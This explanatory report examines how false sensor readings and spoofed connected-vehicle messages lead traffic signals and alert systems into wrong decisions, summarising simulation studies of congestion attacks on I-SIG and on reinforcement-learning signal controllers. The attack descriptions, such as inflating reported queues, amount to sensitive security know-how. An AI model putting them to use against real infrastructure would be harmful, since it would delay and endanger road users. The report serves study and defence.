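# False sensor data and wrong automated decisions in traffic management and emergency response

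## How does a sensor reading become a traffic or emergency decision?

Traffic signals, camera alarms and public warning systems turn measurements into actions, such as a longer green light, a call to the police or an earthquake alert on a phone. Software handles most of the steps between measurement and action, often with nobody watching. The measurements are usually right, but a wrong one can cause a jammed intersection, a detour into worse traffic or a warning for an event that did not happen, even if every later part of the system works as designed.

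The classic road sensor is a detector in the pavement, typically a loop of wire whose electrical signal changes when the metal of a vehicle passes over it. Cameras on poles also detect vehicles, using image-recognition software, and other software searches camera footage for smoke, crashes or guns. Some vehicles broadcast their position and speed to other vehicles or roadside equipment in short radio messages called connected-vehicle messages. Phones running a navigation app supply location data, which the app's operator can use to work out how fast traffic moves on streets without detectors. Microphones pick up gunshots, and seismometers the first motion of an earthquake.

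Every reading goes through five stages. A sensor registers something. A cable or radio link transmits the reading to a computer. Software or a person forms an estimate of the situation, such as "cars are still arriving" or "someone is holding a gun". That estimate leads to a decision, and the decision leads to an action that changes something in the street. The Congressional Research Service's *The ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System and the Federal Role* lists components in nearly the same order, from a sensing network through telemetry and "alert decisionmaking" to mass notification.

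### From a passing car to a longer green

At many American intersections, detectors control the length of the green. FHWA's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an older guide from the Federal Highway Administration that a second edition has since replaced, sets out the logic. On a major road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less, the light first stays green for a fixed minimum, typically 7 to 15 seconds. After that the detector matters. Each time a car leaves the detection zone, a timer starts. If another car arrives before the timer runs out, the timer resets and the green continues. If no car arrives in time and somebody is waiting on a conflicting road, the controller ends the green. Engineers call the timer's limit the passage time (PT) and compute it like this:

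PT = MAH − (Lv + Ld) / (1.47 × v)

MAH is the longest time between successive cars that should keep the light green. The manual recommends 3.0 seconds. Lv and Ld are the lengths of a vehicle and of the detection zone in feet, v is the average approach speed in miles per hour, and 1.47 converts that speed to feet per second. With a 20-foot car, a 6-foot detection zone and an average speed of about 31 mph, the passage time is 2.4 seconds.

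A car holds the light green for at most 2.4 seconds after it leaves the detector. The loop is the sensor, and a cable to the roadside cabinet is the transmission. The controller's estimate is only whether the gap between cars is shorter or longer than 2.4 seconds. The decision is to restart the timer, and the action is to keep the light green. A separate limit, the maximum green, ends the phase if cars keep coming while others wait, and the manual gives broken detectors as one reason for having it. A detector stuck on "car present" therefore wastes green time in every cycle, but it cannot hold the light indefinitely once the controller has registered someone on the other road.

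### From a camera frame to a police call

Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells software that searches footage from existing surveillance cameras for objects resembling firearms. The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, connected it to more than 7,000 cameras. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how the system handles an alert. A camera sends a frame over a network to the software, which marks a possible weapon and assesses the likelihood of a threat. If the alert meets a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff review it before it goes to the school's security personnel. School officials then decide whether the police should come. The system can also notify designated police personnel directly.

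People here help make the estimate and take the decision, but they rely on what the software selects for them: video footage, an enlarged image of the suspected weapon and the status of the alert. On 20 October 2025, someone had already cancelled the alert when officers arrived outside Kenwood High School. According to a lawsuit that Matthews reported, the officers had their guns drawn, ordered four teenagers, one of whom had been eating Doritos, onto their knees and handcuffed them.

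### Three kinds of signal control

A false vehicle reading can affect a traffic signal only if the signal uses sensor data. Fixed-time signals don't, because they follow a preset timetable. FHWA counts immunity to detector failure among the advantages of fixed-time control. However, the timetable cannot respond to unplanned changes in traffic, and it wastes time at isolated intersections where cars arrive at random.

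The 2.4-second timer is an example of actuated control. In a common variant, semi-actuated control, only the minor movements have detectors, and the main road keeps its green until a car is detected on the side street, which engineers call placing a call. Adaptive control computes the timing itself from live measurements. The National Academies' *Signal Timing Manual* (2015), the second edition of the federal guide, describes three steps that adaptive systems share: collecting detector data, calculating timings, and selecting the next settings. Some systems limit how much a timing can change at once. If a phase now gets 15 seconds, the software might consider only values from 10 to 20 for the next round. Others use a rolling horizon. They can evaluate hundreds of options for the next 60 seconds, carry out only the first 5 seconds of the chosen one, and start again. In such a system, a single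 bad reading has only a brief effect, but a persistent error enters every recalculation.

A reinforcement-learning controller is an adaptive controller that has learned its timing policy by trial and reward, usually in simulation. It tries different timings and receives a reward when fewer cars are waiting, according to *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals* from CCAT, a transportation research centre at the University of Michigan. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3% less delay than fixed-time control and 34.4% less than actuated control in a simulation of a single intersection. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), which also used a simulation of one intersection, reports a reduction of 11–32% across movements compared with actuated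 control that the researchers had optimized. The second comparison is stricter, so its smaller gain is probably the better guide.

Neither result comes from a real street. *Sim2Signal* (2026), a benchmark for the gap between simulated and real signals, argues more generally that results "say little about deployment" when a controller is evaluated under the same conditions it was trained in. Raphael Stern, the University of Minnesota engineer who led the CCAT-funded research, still thinks it is only a matter of time before such controllers run real signals.

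### How a busy road comes to look empty

Suppose six cars are waiting at a red light on a side street under semi-actuated control. The controller has registered none of them, so it keeps the main road green. This failure could have several quite different causes.

The loop or its cable may have failed. Either would be a sensor fault, which is a false or missing reading caused by a broken device, a bad communication link or local noise, rather than by an attacker. Data can also be missing when every device works, because none covers the place where the cars are. In an example of adaptive control from the National Academies, cars that join a road past the detector are left out of the calculation. Phone data is likewise missing wherever nobody is running the app.

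If a camera does the detecting instead, its reading can be wrong for several reasons. First, the scene may be ambiguous. Fog, low sun or a parked lorry can leave an image that fits an empty lane as well as a full one, and a person looking at the same image might do no better. Second, the model may misread a clear image. An ordinary detector can miss cars in plain view or mark cars that are not there. A vision-language model, which takes images or video and describes them or answers questions about them in words, can also hallucinate, meaning that it reports something its input does not contain, such as a barrier across the side street with no traffic behind it. Third, somebody may have spoofed the data, which means deliberately sending or staging false data so that a system takes it for a real observation. Spoofing can hide real cars as well as invent them.

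In each of these cases, the controller acts on the same estimate, that the side street is empty, and the six drivers keep waiting. The decision and its effects are the same whether the cause is a broken wire or an attack. The remedies, however, have little in common. A repair crew can fix the loop but can do nothing about fog, and securing the radio link does not stop a model from missing cars.

When traffic engineers know a detector has failed, they can use a standard setting called recall. FHWA describes it as making the controller serve a phase in every cycle, whether or not a car has registered, but somebody has to notice the failure first. The National Academies describe systems that choose among stored timing plans and keep running when some detectors fail. A failed detector either yields a zero or drops out of the calculation, and the system switches off if too many fail. The manual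 treats both the zero and the omission as harmless to the calculation. This is hard to accept for the zero unless the software also flags the detector as failed, because a working detector also reports zero when the road is empty.

### False positives, false negatives and precision

For a system that raises alarms, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The event occurred | The event did not occur |
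|---|---|---|
| **The detector reported it** | True positive | False positive |
| **The detector did not report it** | False negative | True negative |

A false positive is a detector's report of an event that did not occur, and a false negative is a real event that the detector did not report. At a traffic light, a false positive gives a green light to an empty lane, and a false negative leaves a driver waiting. A false positive becomes a false alarm when a person or system passes it on to responders or the public. A false report from a caller can also become a false alarm.

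Precision is the share of a system's alarms that are true. If a detector raises 50 alarms and 10 of them are real, its precision is 20%. Precision doesn't count missed events, so an operator can often improve it by raising the alarm threshold, even though this produces more false negatives. It also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system examines. When an event is rare, most of even a good detector's alarms can be false.

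Companies' own figures are not always enough to calculate precision. According to KTNV's *Las Vegas private school adds AI gun detection technology to campus security*, ZeroEyes, another gun-detection company, has sent its clients about 4,000 alerts in 2026, and more than 160 of them led to police apprehensions. That rate of roughly 4% is not the precision, because an alert about a real gun may not end in an apprehension, and officers can apprehend somebody who turns out to be unarmed.

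### Who acts today

People choose the limits and plans for traffic signals, and the controllers then run second by second without them. Earthquake warning works similarly. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) operates ShakeAlert on the West Coast, where more than 1,300 seismic sensors send ground-motion data to a processing centre that estimates location, magnitude and shaking within seconds. If the estimate passes set thresholds, a message goes to licensed partners, who alert people or trigger automated actions. ShakeAlert detects earthquakes that have already started rather than predicting them, as USGS explains, so a human check would shorten the warning. The drawback, which California's emergency agency acknowledges in Cal OES's *How it Works*, is that in rare circumstances people may receive an alert when there was no earthquake.

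A person still checks most camera alarms. At ZeroEyes, staff in an operations centre look at the image before they notify police and school leaders. The security director of a Colorado school district that bought a similar system, IntelliSee, told CBS News, "People are still making the decisions" (*27J Schools incorporate AI system to detect guns*). Vendors now offer to automate part of this check. NVIDIA's *How Vision AI Agents Work in Smart City Applications* (2026) promotes software that uses vision-language models to detect incidents in city camera feeds and verify the alerts.

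The remaining systems are AI agents, which use models to choose and carry out actions, such as changing a signal plan or sending a unit, rather than only report. Until recently, language-model agents in these roles were mainly a research subject. Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, reviewed many prototypes and still listed hallucination, slow responses and safety assurance among the unsolved problems. In China, agents that control traffic signals may already have moved beyond research. Shanghai has deployed a congestion agent at more than 1,200 intersections, where average speeds rose by 4.1%, according to *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. In Beijing's Chaoyang district, 62 intersections run on cooperating agents that use navigation-app data, roadside video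 and road-network data. One agent diagnoses congestion, another generates the timing plan, and a third sends the plan to the signals, according to Beijing Daily's *AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026). In the Haidian district, another 19 intersections use a large model that produces about 200 timing plans within 50 seconds and can add 1 to 15 seconds of green at a congested intersection, according to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026).

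These reports call for some caution because they describe "agents" and "large models" without explaining how much of the timing comes from a language model and how much from an ordinary optimization program, and they cite no independent evaluation. They do establish that software sold as an agent now sets real signals from live data, and in Chaoyang it apparently does so without a person approving each plan. The evidence for emergency response is weaker. Airport Technology's *From insight to action* relays a Huawei executive's account of an agent in Shenzhen that analysed over 740,000 images around a typhoon, with more than 2,800 early warnings going out to prepare front-line staff. Those staff could still judge for themselves.

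In two North American systems, engineers approve or make the changes to signal timing. Miovision (2026), a Canadian vendor, uses a generative-AI assistant to find badly timed intersections and a separate optimizer to write new plans, which engineers review before deployment. Washington's transport department, DDOT, monitors more than 1,600 signals with data from vehicles on the road, and its engineers do the retiming. Dubai, by contrast, plans to let AI adjust its signals dynamically using camera data, and expects to connect them all to one control centre by early 2027, according to Gulf News' *Dubai's traffic lights will soon predict jams before they happen*.

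Tokyo's police plan to start using AI, in April 2027 at the earliest, on the roughly 8,000 traffic signals that their control centre already operates remotely. The Korean article *日도쿄, AI 신호등 전면 확대..."정체 줄이고 물류 효율 높인다* by 오, citing the Nikkei newspaper, adds that after an accident the software will propose a timing change to the centre's staff, whose numbers will stay the same. The plan excludes the city's other 8,000 or so signals, which run on a fixed cycle.

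## How can one vehicle's false data jam an intersection?

Each connected car sends messages about ten times a second, and a traffic signal can receive them from hundreds of metres away. A controller can use these messages to calculate when each car will arrive and plan the green lights accordingly, but this means that false data from any connected car can affect the signal timing. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2018) simulated such attacks in *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* and found that a single vehicle sending false data could jam an entire approach to an intersection.

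Chen and colleagues studied the Intelligent Traffic Signal System, or I-SIG, which the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) sponsored. According to the University of Arizona's *Multi-Modal Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (2016), I-SIG came out of a larger project led by the university, with the University of California and the companies Savari and Econolite as partners. Its code was public, and engineers had tried it at real intersections in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California. Chen and colleagues credit it with cutting total vehicle delay by 26.6% when no vehicle sends false data.

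### How I-SIG plans a green light

I-SIG runs on a roadside unit, a small computer with a radio at the intersection. A typical American intersection has eight phases, or signals for separate movements. Four are for left turns and four are for traffic going straight. I-SIG groups the phases into stages that alternate between the two crossing streets. It sets how long each phase stays green, within the usual minimum and maximum, and the order of phases within each stage.

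The planner first estimates when each car will reach the stop line. For a moving car, it divides the distance to the line by the car's speed. A car 150 metres away at 15 metres per second will arrive in 10 seconds, so the planner adds one car to the count for its phase at second 10. Cars already standing in a queue count as arriving at second 0. The resulting table shows how many cars are expected for each phase at each second, up to 130 seconds ahead.

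From this table, the planner estimates the delay of any possible plan. If the queue ahead of a car will have cleared when the car arrives, its delay is zero. Otherwise:

delay of one car = time it can leave − time it arrives

The planner searches for the green times that minimize the sum of these delays. Checking every combination would take too long, so it uses dynamic programming, which builds the best plan from the best partial plans. For each amount of time a partial plan could take, the planner keeps only the one with the least total delay, then extends the plans it kept by another stage. It skips any phase that no car is waiting for or approaching. As in other rolling-horizon systems, the planner applies only the first stage of the plan, along with the order of phases in the second, before planning again from a new snapshot of the traffic.

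The planner has to finish within one minimum green, usually 5 to 7 seconds, on a cheap outdoor computer. This limits how many stages it can add to give every car a turn. I-SIG's developers told Chen and colleagues that planning three stages took more than 3 seconds on their roadside units, which was too risky once other tasks and radio delays were added. Two stages took about 1.2 seconds, so the developers made two the default, which gives each street one turn per plan. In ordinary traffic this looks like a sensible compromise, because it adds only 6.5% to total delay compared with five stages.

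A two-stage plan may not have room for every car. I-SIG therefore first finds the plans that leave the fewest cars unserved, then chooses the one with the least delay among them.

### A valid signature on a false position

The attack works without breaking any encryption. In the certificate system USDOT designed for connected vehicles, each car signs its messages digitally, so a receiver can verify that a message came from a device with a valid certificate and that nobody altered it on the way. Chen and colleagues assume that this system works, that the attacker cannot break into the roadside unit or pose as another car, and that there is only one attacking vehicle at the intersection, which might be parked at a nearby petrol station.

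The attacker controls that vehicle's electronics, so the car sends messages under its own identity, with a correct signature, but with a false position and speed. The certificate system cannot catch this, because a signature only establishes who sent a message, not whether the reported position and speed are true. The researchers state on their project page, *Congestion Attack on CV-based Traffic Signal Control*, that the certificates would not prevent the attack.

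I-SIG checked that a reported position was within its map of the intersection, but a false position could also pass that check. It had no other data about the vehicle, such as from a camera or loop detector, to compare with the message.

To support the assumption that an attacker could take over a car's electronics, Chen and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers took over other vehicle components, and they compare it to owners unlocking their own smartphones. The comparison seems fair, since the attacker may well own the car. A more demanding assumption is that the attacker knows I-SIG's planning method, the map and the signal settings.

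The possible harm is also limited. False messages cannot turn conflicting lights green at the same time or override the minimum and maximum green times, which the signal cabinet's hardware protects. The experiments therefore measured delay rather than crashes.

### One late car

Suppose 12 cars are waiting on a side street. The last real car on the main road will pass in 10 seconds, but a false message reports one more car there, approaching slowly and due in 30 seconds. Keeping the main road green for it would make each of the 12 drivers wait another 20 seconds, or 240 seconds in total. Making the reported car wait for the next green might delay it by 40 seconds. A planner that only minimized total delay would switch to the side street.

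When I-SIG plans only two stages, the main road gets only one turn. A car that misses it counts as unserved, and the priority rule ranks any plan that serves every car above any plan that does not. The main road therefore stays green for a car that does not exist while 12 real cars wait. If the false arrival is late enough, the planner also lengthens the earlier phases to move the later green closer to the expected arrival, which delays the other street even more.

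Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage". They measured it on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic at a generic intersection, with about 100 vehicles in each. For every snapshot, they tried all 1,000-plus combinations of arrival time and phase that a single false message could contain, and kept the most harmful one. With every vehicle connected and two planning stages, total delay rose in 99.9% of the snapshots, by an average of 68.1%, which is an upper bound for a single planning decision. The average increase was about 1,079 seconds per snapshot, or roughly 11 seconds per vehicle.

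To compare this with an intersection that doesn't use I-SIG at all, set the delay there to 1. I-SIG reduces it by 26.6%, to 0.734, and the attack then raises that by 68.1%:

0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234

Combining I-SIG's 26.6% reduction in delay with the attack's 68.1% increase suggests that traffic under attack is 23.4% worse off than if nobody had installed the system. I would treat this only as a rough indication that one car sending false data can cancel the system's whole benefit, because the two figures come from different intersections. The 26.6% comes from the I-SIG project's own documentation, while the 68.1% comes from a simulation that estimated delay with the planner's own formula.

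Trying every option took 24.5 minutes on a single processor core, which is too slow for a real attacker because traffic changes within seconds. An attack using a shorter search that fits the time available still raised delay by 68.0%.

With five planning stages, the planner can postpone a late car to a second turn, and the worst false message raised delay by 11.5%, down from 68.1% with fewer stages. Most of the remaining harm came from false cars that made the planner open an unneeded phase, which wastes at least the minimum green, or extend a green by a few seconds. With more than four stages, a late arrival was not the most harmful option in any snapshot. The last vehicle advantage is thus a side effect of limited computing power, not of the goal of minimizing total delay.

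### A queue of cars that do not exist

All of this assumes that nearly every vehicle is connected. Chen and colleagues cite a USDOT estimate that reaching 95% would take 25 to 30 years from the start of a federal requirement for radios in new cars, which was still a proposal in 2018. Below 95%, a planner that counted only connected cars would serve the others badly, so I-SIG estimates where the unconnected cars are before it plans.

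To estimate the queue in each lane, the software finds the stopped connected car farthest from the stop line. It assumes the queue stretches from that car to the line, and divides the distance by 6.56 metres, the space it allows for each waiting car. If the farthest stopped car is 33 metres back, the estimate is about five cars. This is reasonable when the data is accurate, because a car that has stopped well short of a red light usually has others in front of it.

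If a false message reports a stopped car 131 metres back in the same lane, the estimate rises to about 20 cars. That single message has added 15 cars, 14 of which no message reported. The planner then gives this lane extra green time, and real drivers elsewhere wait longer. In their conference slides, Chen and colleagues call this weakness the "curse of the transition period". They argue that any controller in this period is inherently more sensitive to false data, because it has fewer reports to work with and each one affects the result more.

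In the snapshots, false queues raised total delay by about a third, whether 25%, 50% or 75% of vehicles were connected. A late arrival still did more harm than a false queue with two planning stages, but the false queue was nearly always worse with five.

The researchers then simulated a real intersection near the University of Michigan. They filmed it from 4 to 5 p.m. on 16 May 2017 and counted the cars in each lane by hand. They entered the counts, the intersection's map and its signal phases into VISSIM, a commercial traffic simulator. The attack now ran for an hour, with a new false message whenever I-SIG made a plan, and the researchers repeated each test three times with different random traffic. They measured the delay directly from the simulated cars' movements. The table gives the average increase in total delay.

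| Vehicles connected | Two planning stages (default) | Five planning stages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 4.8% |
| 75% | 61.7% | 181.6% |
| 50% | 64.2% | 193.3% |
| 25% | 46.2% | 133.2% |

The least vulnerable setting by far was five planning stages with every vehicle connected. The increase there was 4.8%, less than half of what the snapshots had suggested, because the attacker had to predict traffic several seconds ahead and was often wrong. For example, the attack achieved nothing if a real car turned up in the phase that the false car was supposed to open.

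However, I-SIG had its worst results with the same five stages and fewer connected vehicles. Five-stage planning can postpone some cars to improve the overall plan, and a sustained attack can make it postpone the same cars repeatedly. The snapshots could not show this because each covered only one planning decision. Two-stage planning does not allow postponement, so the harm did not build up in the same way. But the hour-long tests used late arrivals against two-stage planning and false queues against five-stage planning with unconnected vehicles, so they do not show how a sustained false queue would affect two-stage planning.

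### How the jam forms

The worst congestion began in the left-turn lanes, which are shorter than the lanes for traffic going straight. With the false queues added, the planner counted more than 80 cars waiting to go straight, and it gave the left turns only their minimum green time. Cars arrived to turn left faster than they could clear the intersection, so their queue outgrew the turning lane and blocked drivers going straight in the lane beside it. Those drivers added real cars to the straight-ahead queue, and the left turns continued to get the minimum.

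In a run with 75% of vehicles connected, the northbound approach became blocked after about 19 minutes. The blockage cleared 10 minutes later, returned within as little as a minute, and kept recurring until the end of the hour. Nearly 600 vehicles arrived on that approach during the jam. The trip through it normally took 27.7 seconds, but about half of these vehicles needed nearly three minutes, and 22% needed more than seven. At least one approach became blocked in this way in every run with false queues and five planning stages.

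The seven-minute trips and the 68.1% appear close together in the paper's summary, but they come from different versions of I-SIG. The 68.1% was measured on the default version, which plans in two stages, with every vehicle connected. The seven-minute trips occurred under five-stage planning, which the roadside units of the time were too slow to run. For an attack on I-SIG's default settings in 2018, the better guide would have been the table's left-hand column, where delay rose by between 46% and 67%.

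Chen and colleagues propose faster roadside computers as one remedy, and these would largely remove the last vehicle advantage. But if most cars were still unconnected and I-SIG still estimated queues the same way, faster computers would also make five-stage planning possible, which would allow the most severe jams in the study. The queue estimate therefore has to be fixed first, or at least at the same time. The researchers call it the most urgent problem.

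### An attacker who does not know the software

The planning methods of most commercial signal systems are secret. In *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal*, Huang, Wong and colleagues (2020) therefore considered an attacker who cannot read the code. Four of them had also worked on the 2018 study, so this follow-up is not an independent check.

The attacker can still receive the radio messages that cars and the roadside unit broadcast, which give the cars' positions and speeds and the state of the lights. Huang and colleagues trained a statistical model on 30 hours of simulated traffic, containing 2,206 planning decisions, to predict I-SIG's timing from such data. The number of approaching vehicles and the arrival time of the last one were enough for a good prediction. When the model controlled the signals, without false data, total delay was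 only 1.5% higher than under I-SIG. Someone who can watch the intersection for long enough can therefore learn much about how I-SIG sets the lights, even if its algorithm is kept secret.

The attacks did less harm than in the earlier study. In five-hour simulations of a single intersection with two-stage planning, one false vehicle per planning decision raised total delay by 19%, and up to ten raised it by 23%. The attacker's ignorance probably explains some of the drop from about 67% to 19%, but Huang and colleagues also used a different intersection and different traffic. Their attacker chose the message that would change the signal timing the most, which isn't necessarily the one that causes the most delay.

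A group of up to ten false vehicles, which only increased the number of cars on the approach, did little more harm than a single false vehicle that claimed a late arrival (23% versus 19%). This fits Chen and colleagues' explanation of the last vehicle advantage.

Huang and colleagues tested only I-SIG, so their results cannot be used to rank it against other controllers. Signals that learn their own timing need separate evidence, which the next section covers.

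Chen and colleagues doubt that software could spot the false messages by their content, because an attacker who controls all the data about a vehicle can make its movements look normal. They would rather compare the messages with data from sensors that the road authority controls. Huang and colleagues are more hopeful, because a vehicle that claims a very late arrival must also report an unusually slow approach. I think they have the better argument for late arrivals. The radio range in their simulation is 300 metres, and a car at 35 mph covers that in about 19 seconds, so any later arrival requires a lower speed. Chen and colleagues' doubt seems justified for false queues, because it is normal for a car to be standing still some distance from a red light.

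### What became of I-SIG

Chen and colleagues reported their findings to USDOT's pilot office and to the sites in New York City and Tampa, Florida, where I-SIG was being prepared for use. These two cities and Wyoming made up the department's Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program. Tampa planned to equip about 1,600 cars, 10 buses and 10 trolleys, at a total cost of about $19 million, according to USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program* (2018).

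That was far too few vehicles for I-SIG. The same document says Tampa's expressway authority was to receive funding for video detectors, which would supply the traffic data that connected cars could not. ITS Digest's *Keeping the Green Wave Going* gives the project's explanation that the study had too few cars to measure queues, so roadside cameras and radar estimated the position of the last car in line. This workaround happens to replace the queue-length estimate that a false message could lengthen, although cameras and radar also make errors.

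I-SIG never became fully operational during the operating phase of the Tampa pilot. In *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Independent Evaluation*, Balke and Simek (2022) list it as "planned but not deployed" and say the authority was still working on it for a later phase. Other parts of the pilot, mainly driver warnings, did run, but many had high false-warning rates even without an attacker. At the end of the expressway's reversible lanes, only 9 of 150 forward-collision warnings (6%) were true positives, according to USDOT's *Before-and-After Study of Connected Vehicle Applications Reveals Mobility Benefits in Travel Time* (2021).

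Hartman, Wunderlich and colleagues (2023) report in *Advancing Interoperable Connectivity Deployment* that all three pilots ended between 2020 and 2022. They write that the limitations of an emerging technology reduced the impact of many applications. The difficulties they discuss include the pandemic and changes to the radio spectrum available for vehicle messages. California's state transport department, Caltrans, adapted its signal software to run I-SIG's parent system on a test bed, and it names the low share of connected vehicles as a constraint there too.

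As of 2026, the federal pilots have been over for about four years, and none of these reports shows I-SIG in daily use on an ordinary city street. The attack has been demonstrated only in simulation. Chen and colleagues did not try it at a real intersection because of the cost and ethics of a test that would have needed hundreds of real vehicles.

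## Are traffic signals that learn more exposed to false data?

I-SIG's engineers had written, and could change, the priority rule that made it keep the main road green for a car that did not exist. A reinforcement-learning controller instead follows a neural network with parameters set by training, so researchers mostly learn how it reacts to false data by testing it in a simulator. In one such test, a false queue nearly tripled the average wait. Whether false data makes a learned signal perform worse than an ordinary timetable depends on how good the timetable is and which readings are wrong.

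### From sixteen numbers to a green light

Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, a preprint from October, simulated a four-way intersection in Cologne with eight signal-controlled lanes, two on each approach. The controller gets its traffic data only from connected-vehicle reports. Every 10 seconds it receives 16 numbers, the queue length in each lane and the time the first car there has waited. It then chooses one of eight phases, each a set of movements that can safely have a green light together. If it keeps the current phase, those lanes get another 10 seconds of green. If it switches, there are 3 seconds of yellow and then 7 seconds of green.

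During training, the controller receives a reward after each choice:

reward = (fall in waiting time / 200) + (fall in queue length / 40)

Waiting time is the sum of the first car's wait in each of the eight lanes, in seconds, and queue length is the total number of queuing cars. If a choice cuts the waiting time from 120 to 80 seconds and the queues from 20 cars to 14, the reward is 40/200 + 6/40 = 0.35. A choice that makes both worse gets a negative reward. Over 100,000 training steps, the policy shifts towards the phases that give the highest immediate and later rewards combined.

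The queues in training were all real, so giving a long queue a green light usually worked well, and the controller had no chance to learn that a report might be false. Saleh and colleagues froze the policy before testing it, so it no longer learned from results. If a report then includes ten cars that do not exist, the controller gives them a green light, and the policy does not change when nobody drives through.

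Signal controllers that learn have hardly been tested outside simulation. Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, wrote that no signal controller based on reinforcement learning had been deployed, and listed uncertain vehicle detection among four obstacles. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MDRC*, have since run one for just over nine hours on a test system at a real intersection, with four roadside radars and a commercial signal controller. A roadside computer checked each recommended phase against the permitted phases and timings before passing it on. As with I-SIG, bad data in such a system can cause long waits but should not be able to turn conflicting lights green.

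### An invented queue in Cologne

The attacker in Cologne can only add invented cars to the queue reported on the northern approach. The attacker cannot erase real cars, change the reports from the other three approaches or read the controller's internals. The average wait is 5.3 seconds without an attack, 15.4 seconds with up to 10 invented cars in each of the two northern lanes, and 27.2 seconds with up to 20 per lane.

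The drivers on the other three approaches bear nearly all of the added delay:

| Average wait | No attack | Up to 10 invented cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's approach | 2.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Other three approaches | 3.2 s | 14.8 s |
| All vehicles in the simulation | 5.3 s | 15.4 s |

The bottom row also includes vehicles outside the eight controlled lanes, so it is not an average of the two rows above it.

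The attacker falsifies about 77% of the reports, so the northern approach often still looks busy after a green light has cleared its real cars. Its share of the green time rose from 46% to 66% with 10 invented cars per lane and to 72% with 20. The controller also switched phases less often than before, so wasted yellow time did not cause the delay.

Saleh and colleagues repeated the attack on five other controllers that they had trained in the same way. With up to 10 invented cars per lane, the average wait rose from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds, and all five controllers had waits between 10.0 and 13.3 seconds. The controller behind the 15.4-second figure was therefore one of the more vulnerable ones, and it is more accurate to say that this attack roughly doubles the wait. The attack also increased waits when the researchers changed the amount of traffic, from 2.9 to 10.8 seconds with 20% less traffic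 and from 8.3 to 17.4 seconds with 20% more.

This attacker has more power over the data than the one who attacked I-SIG with a single car's signed messages. The attacker sets the total for a whole approach, either through a compromised device that reports it or through a transmitter that poses as many cars. Saleh and colleagues say they do not claim that one properly certified car could pass for ten. If vehicle certificates work as intended, the attacker would need to compromise the reporting device or obtain extra certificates.

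### Why the crudest lie was enough

In the attack behind these figures, the attacker watches the traffic on the northern approach and the state of the lights, trains a model to imitate the controller, and uses it to work out which false count is most likely to change the next phase. This model matched the controller's choices 79% of the time. A version trained on data from all four approaches matched them 99% of the time, but the attack did about the same damage, 16.7 seconds with 10 invented cars per lane and 26.7 seconds with 20.

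Saleh and colleagues also tested an attacker with no model, who always reported the largest permitted queue. The average wait was 17.5 seconds with 10 invented cars per lane and 28.4 with 20, at least as bad as under the learned attack. A bigger false queue attracts more green time, so an attacker who can only add cars already knows to add as many as possible. The learned attack mostly did the same, pushing both lanes to the limit. Under the same restriction, full access to the controller's internals added almost nothing (17.0 seconds, against 16.4 for the imitation model in the same test). Keeping the policy secret would therefore give little protection.

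Adding a random number of cars did less harm, with waits of 9.8 and 16.2 seconds. The preprint attributes this to random inflation spreading the false cars out instead of concentrating them, but it may also add fewer of them. If the random numbers were spread evenly between zero and the limit, a limit of 20 would add about 10 cars on average, and its 16.2-second wait is close to the 17.5 seconds from a constant 10. Even the 9.8-second wait is 85% above normal, though the preprint describes random inflation as a failure. A faulty detector that erratically overcounts cars on one approach might do similar damage without any attacker.

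### Lying for a shorter wait

The Cologne attacker gained only half a second on the northern approach, so an ordinary driver would have little reason to try the attack. Qu, Tang and Ma (2021), in *Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems with Colluding Vehicles*, earlier studied drivers who lie to get through faster. They simulated 493 vehicles in Monaco on a network with 30 signals controlled by reinforcement learning. The signals counted the vehicles that reported their presence. A random group of 30 vehicles colluded, and each could pose as up to ten vehicles. As in Cologne, the attack assumes that a car can carry several certificates.

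The colluding vehicles learned over about 3,000 simulated runs when to exaggerate and by how much. Their average wait fell from 15.3 to 1.2 seconds, while everyone else's rose from 25.3 to 40.9 seconds. By a simple calculation from these averages, for each second the group saved in total, the other drivers together waited about 17 seconds longer. But the effect on other drivers varied a lot between the five random groups that Qu and colleagues tried, and with one group their wait fell slightly.

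Here too, the crude approach worked nearly as well as the learned one. When all 30 vehicles claimed to be ten at every opportunity, their wait fell to 2.0 seconds, a reduction about 94% as large as the trained group's. Always making the same claim requires no training, which undermines one of the defences that Qu and colleagues propose. They suggest updating the signals' policy frequently, reasoning that colluders could not keep up because 1,000 training runs would take at least a year in real life.

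### Is a fixed timetable safer?

Raphael Stern, a University of Minnesota engineer, calls fixed-time signals "bulletproof" against cyberattacks, according to CCAT. His evidence comes from a simulation of four intersections in Hennepin County, Minnesota, which used real traffic patterns for peak and off-peak hours. In *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, Stern and Kiani (2026) gave each intersection its own learned controller, which received counts of arriving and departing vehicles and was rewarded for reducing waiting time. They compared these controllers with a fixed-time plan based on Webster's method, a standard way to calculate signal timings from expected traffic.

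The attack added false vehicles to the count for one randomly chosen phase at each intersection, at five levels averaging from one to five vehicles. Stern and Kiani ran each level ten times for 45 simulated minutes and counted the stopped vehicles. With accurate data, fewer vehicles stopped under the learned controllers than under the fixed-time plan. As the false counts grew, the learned controllers performed worse, while the fixed-time plan was unaffected. At peak hour, demand was too high for any of the controllers to handle, but the learned ones still had an advantage until the attack began.

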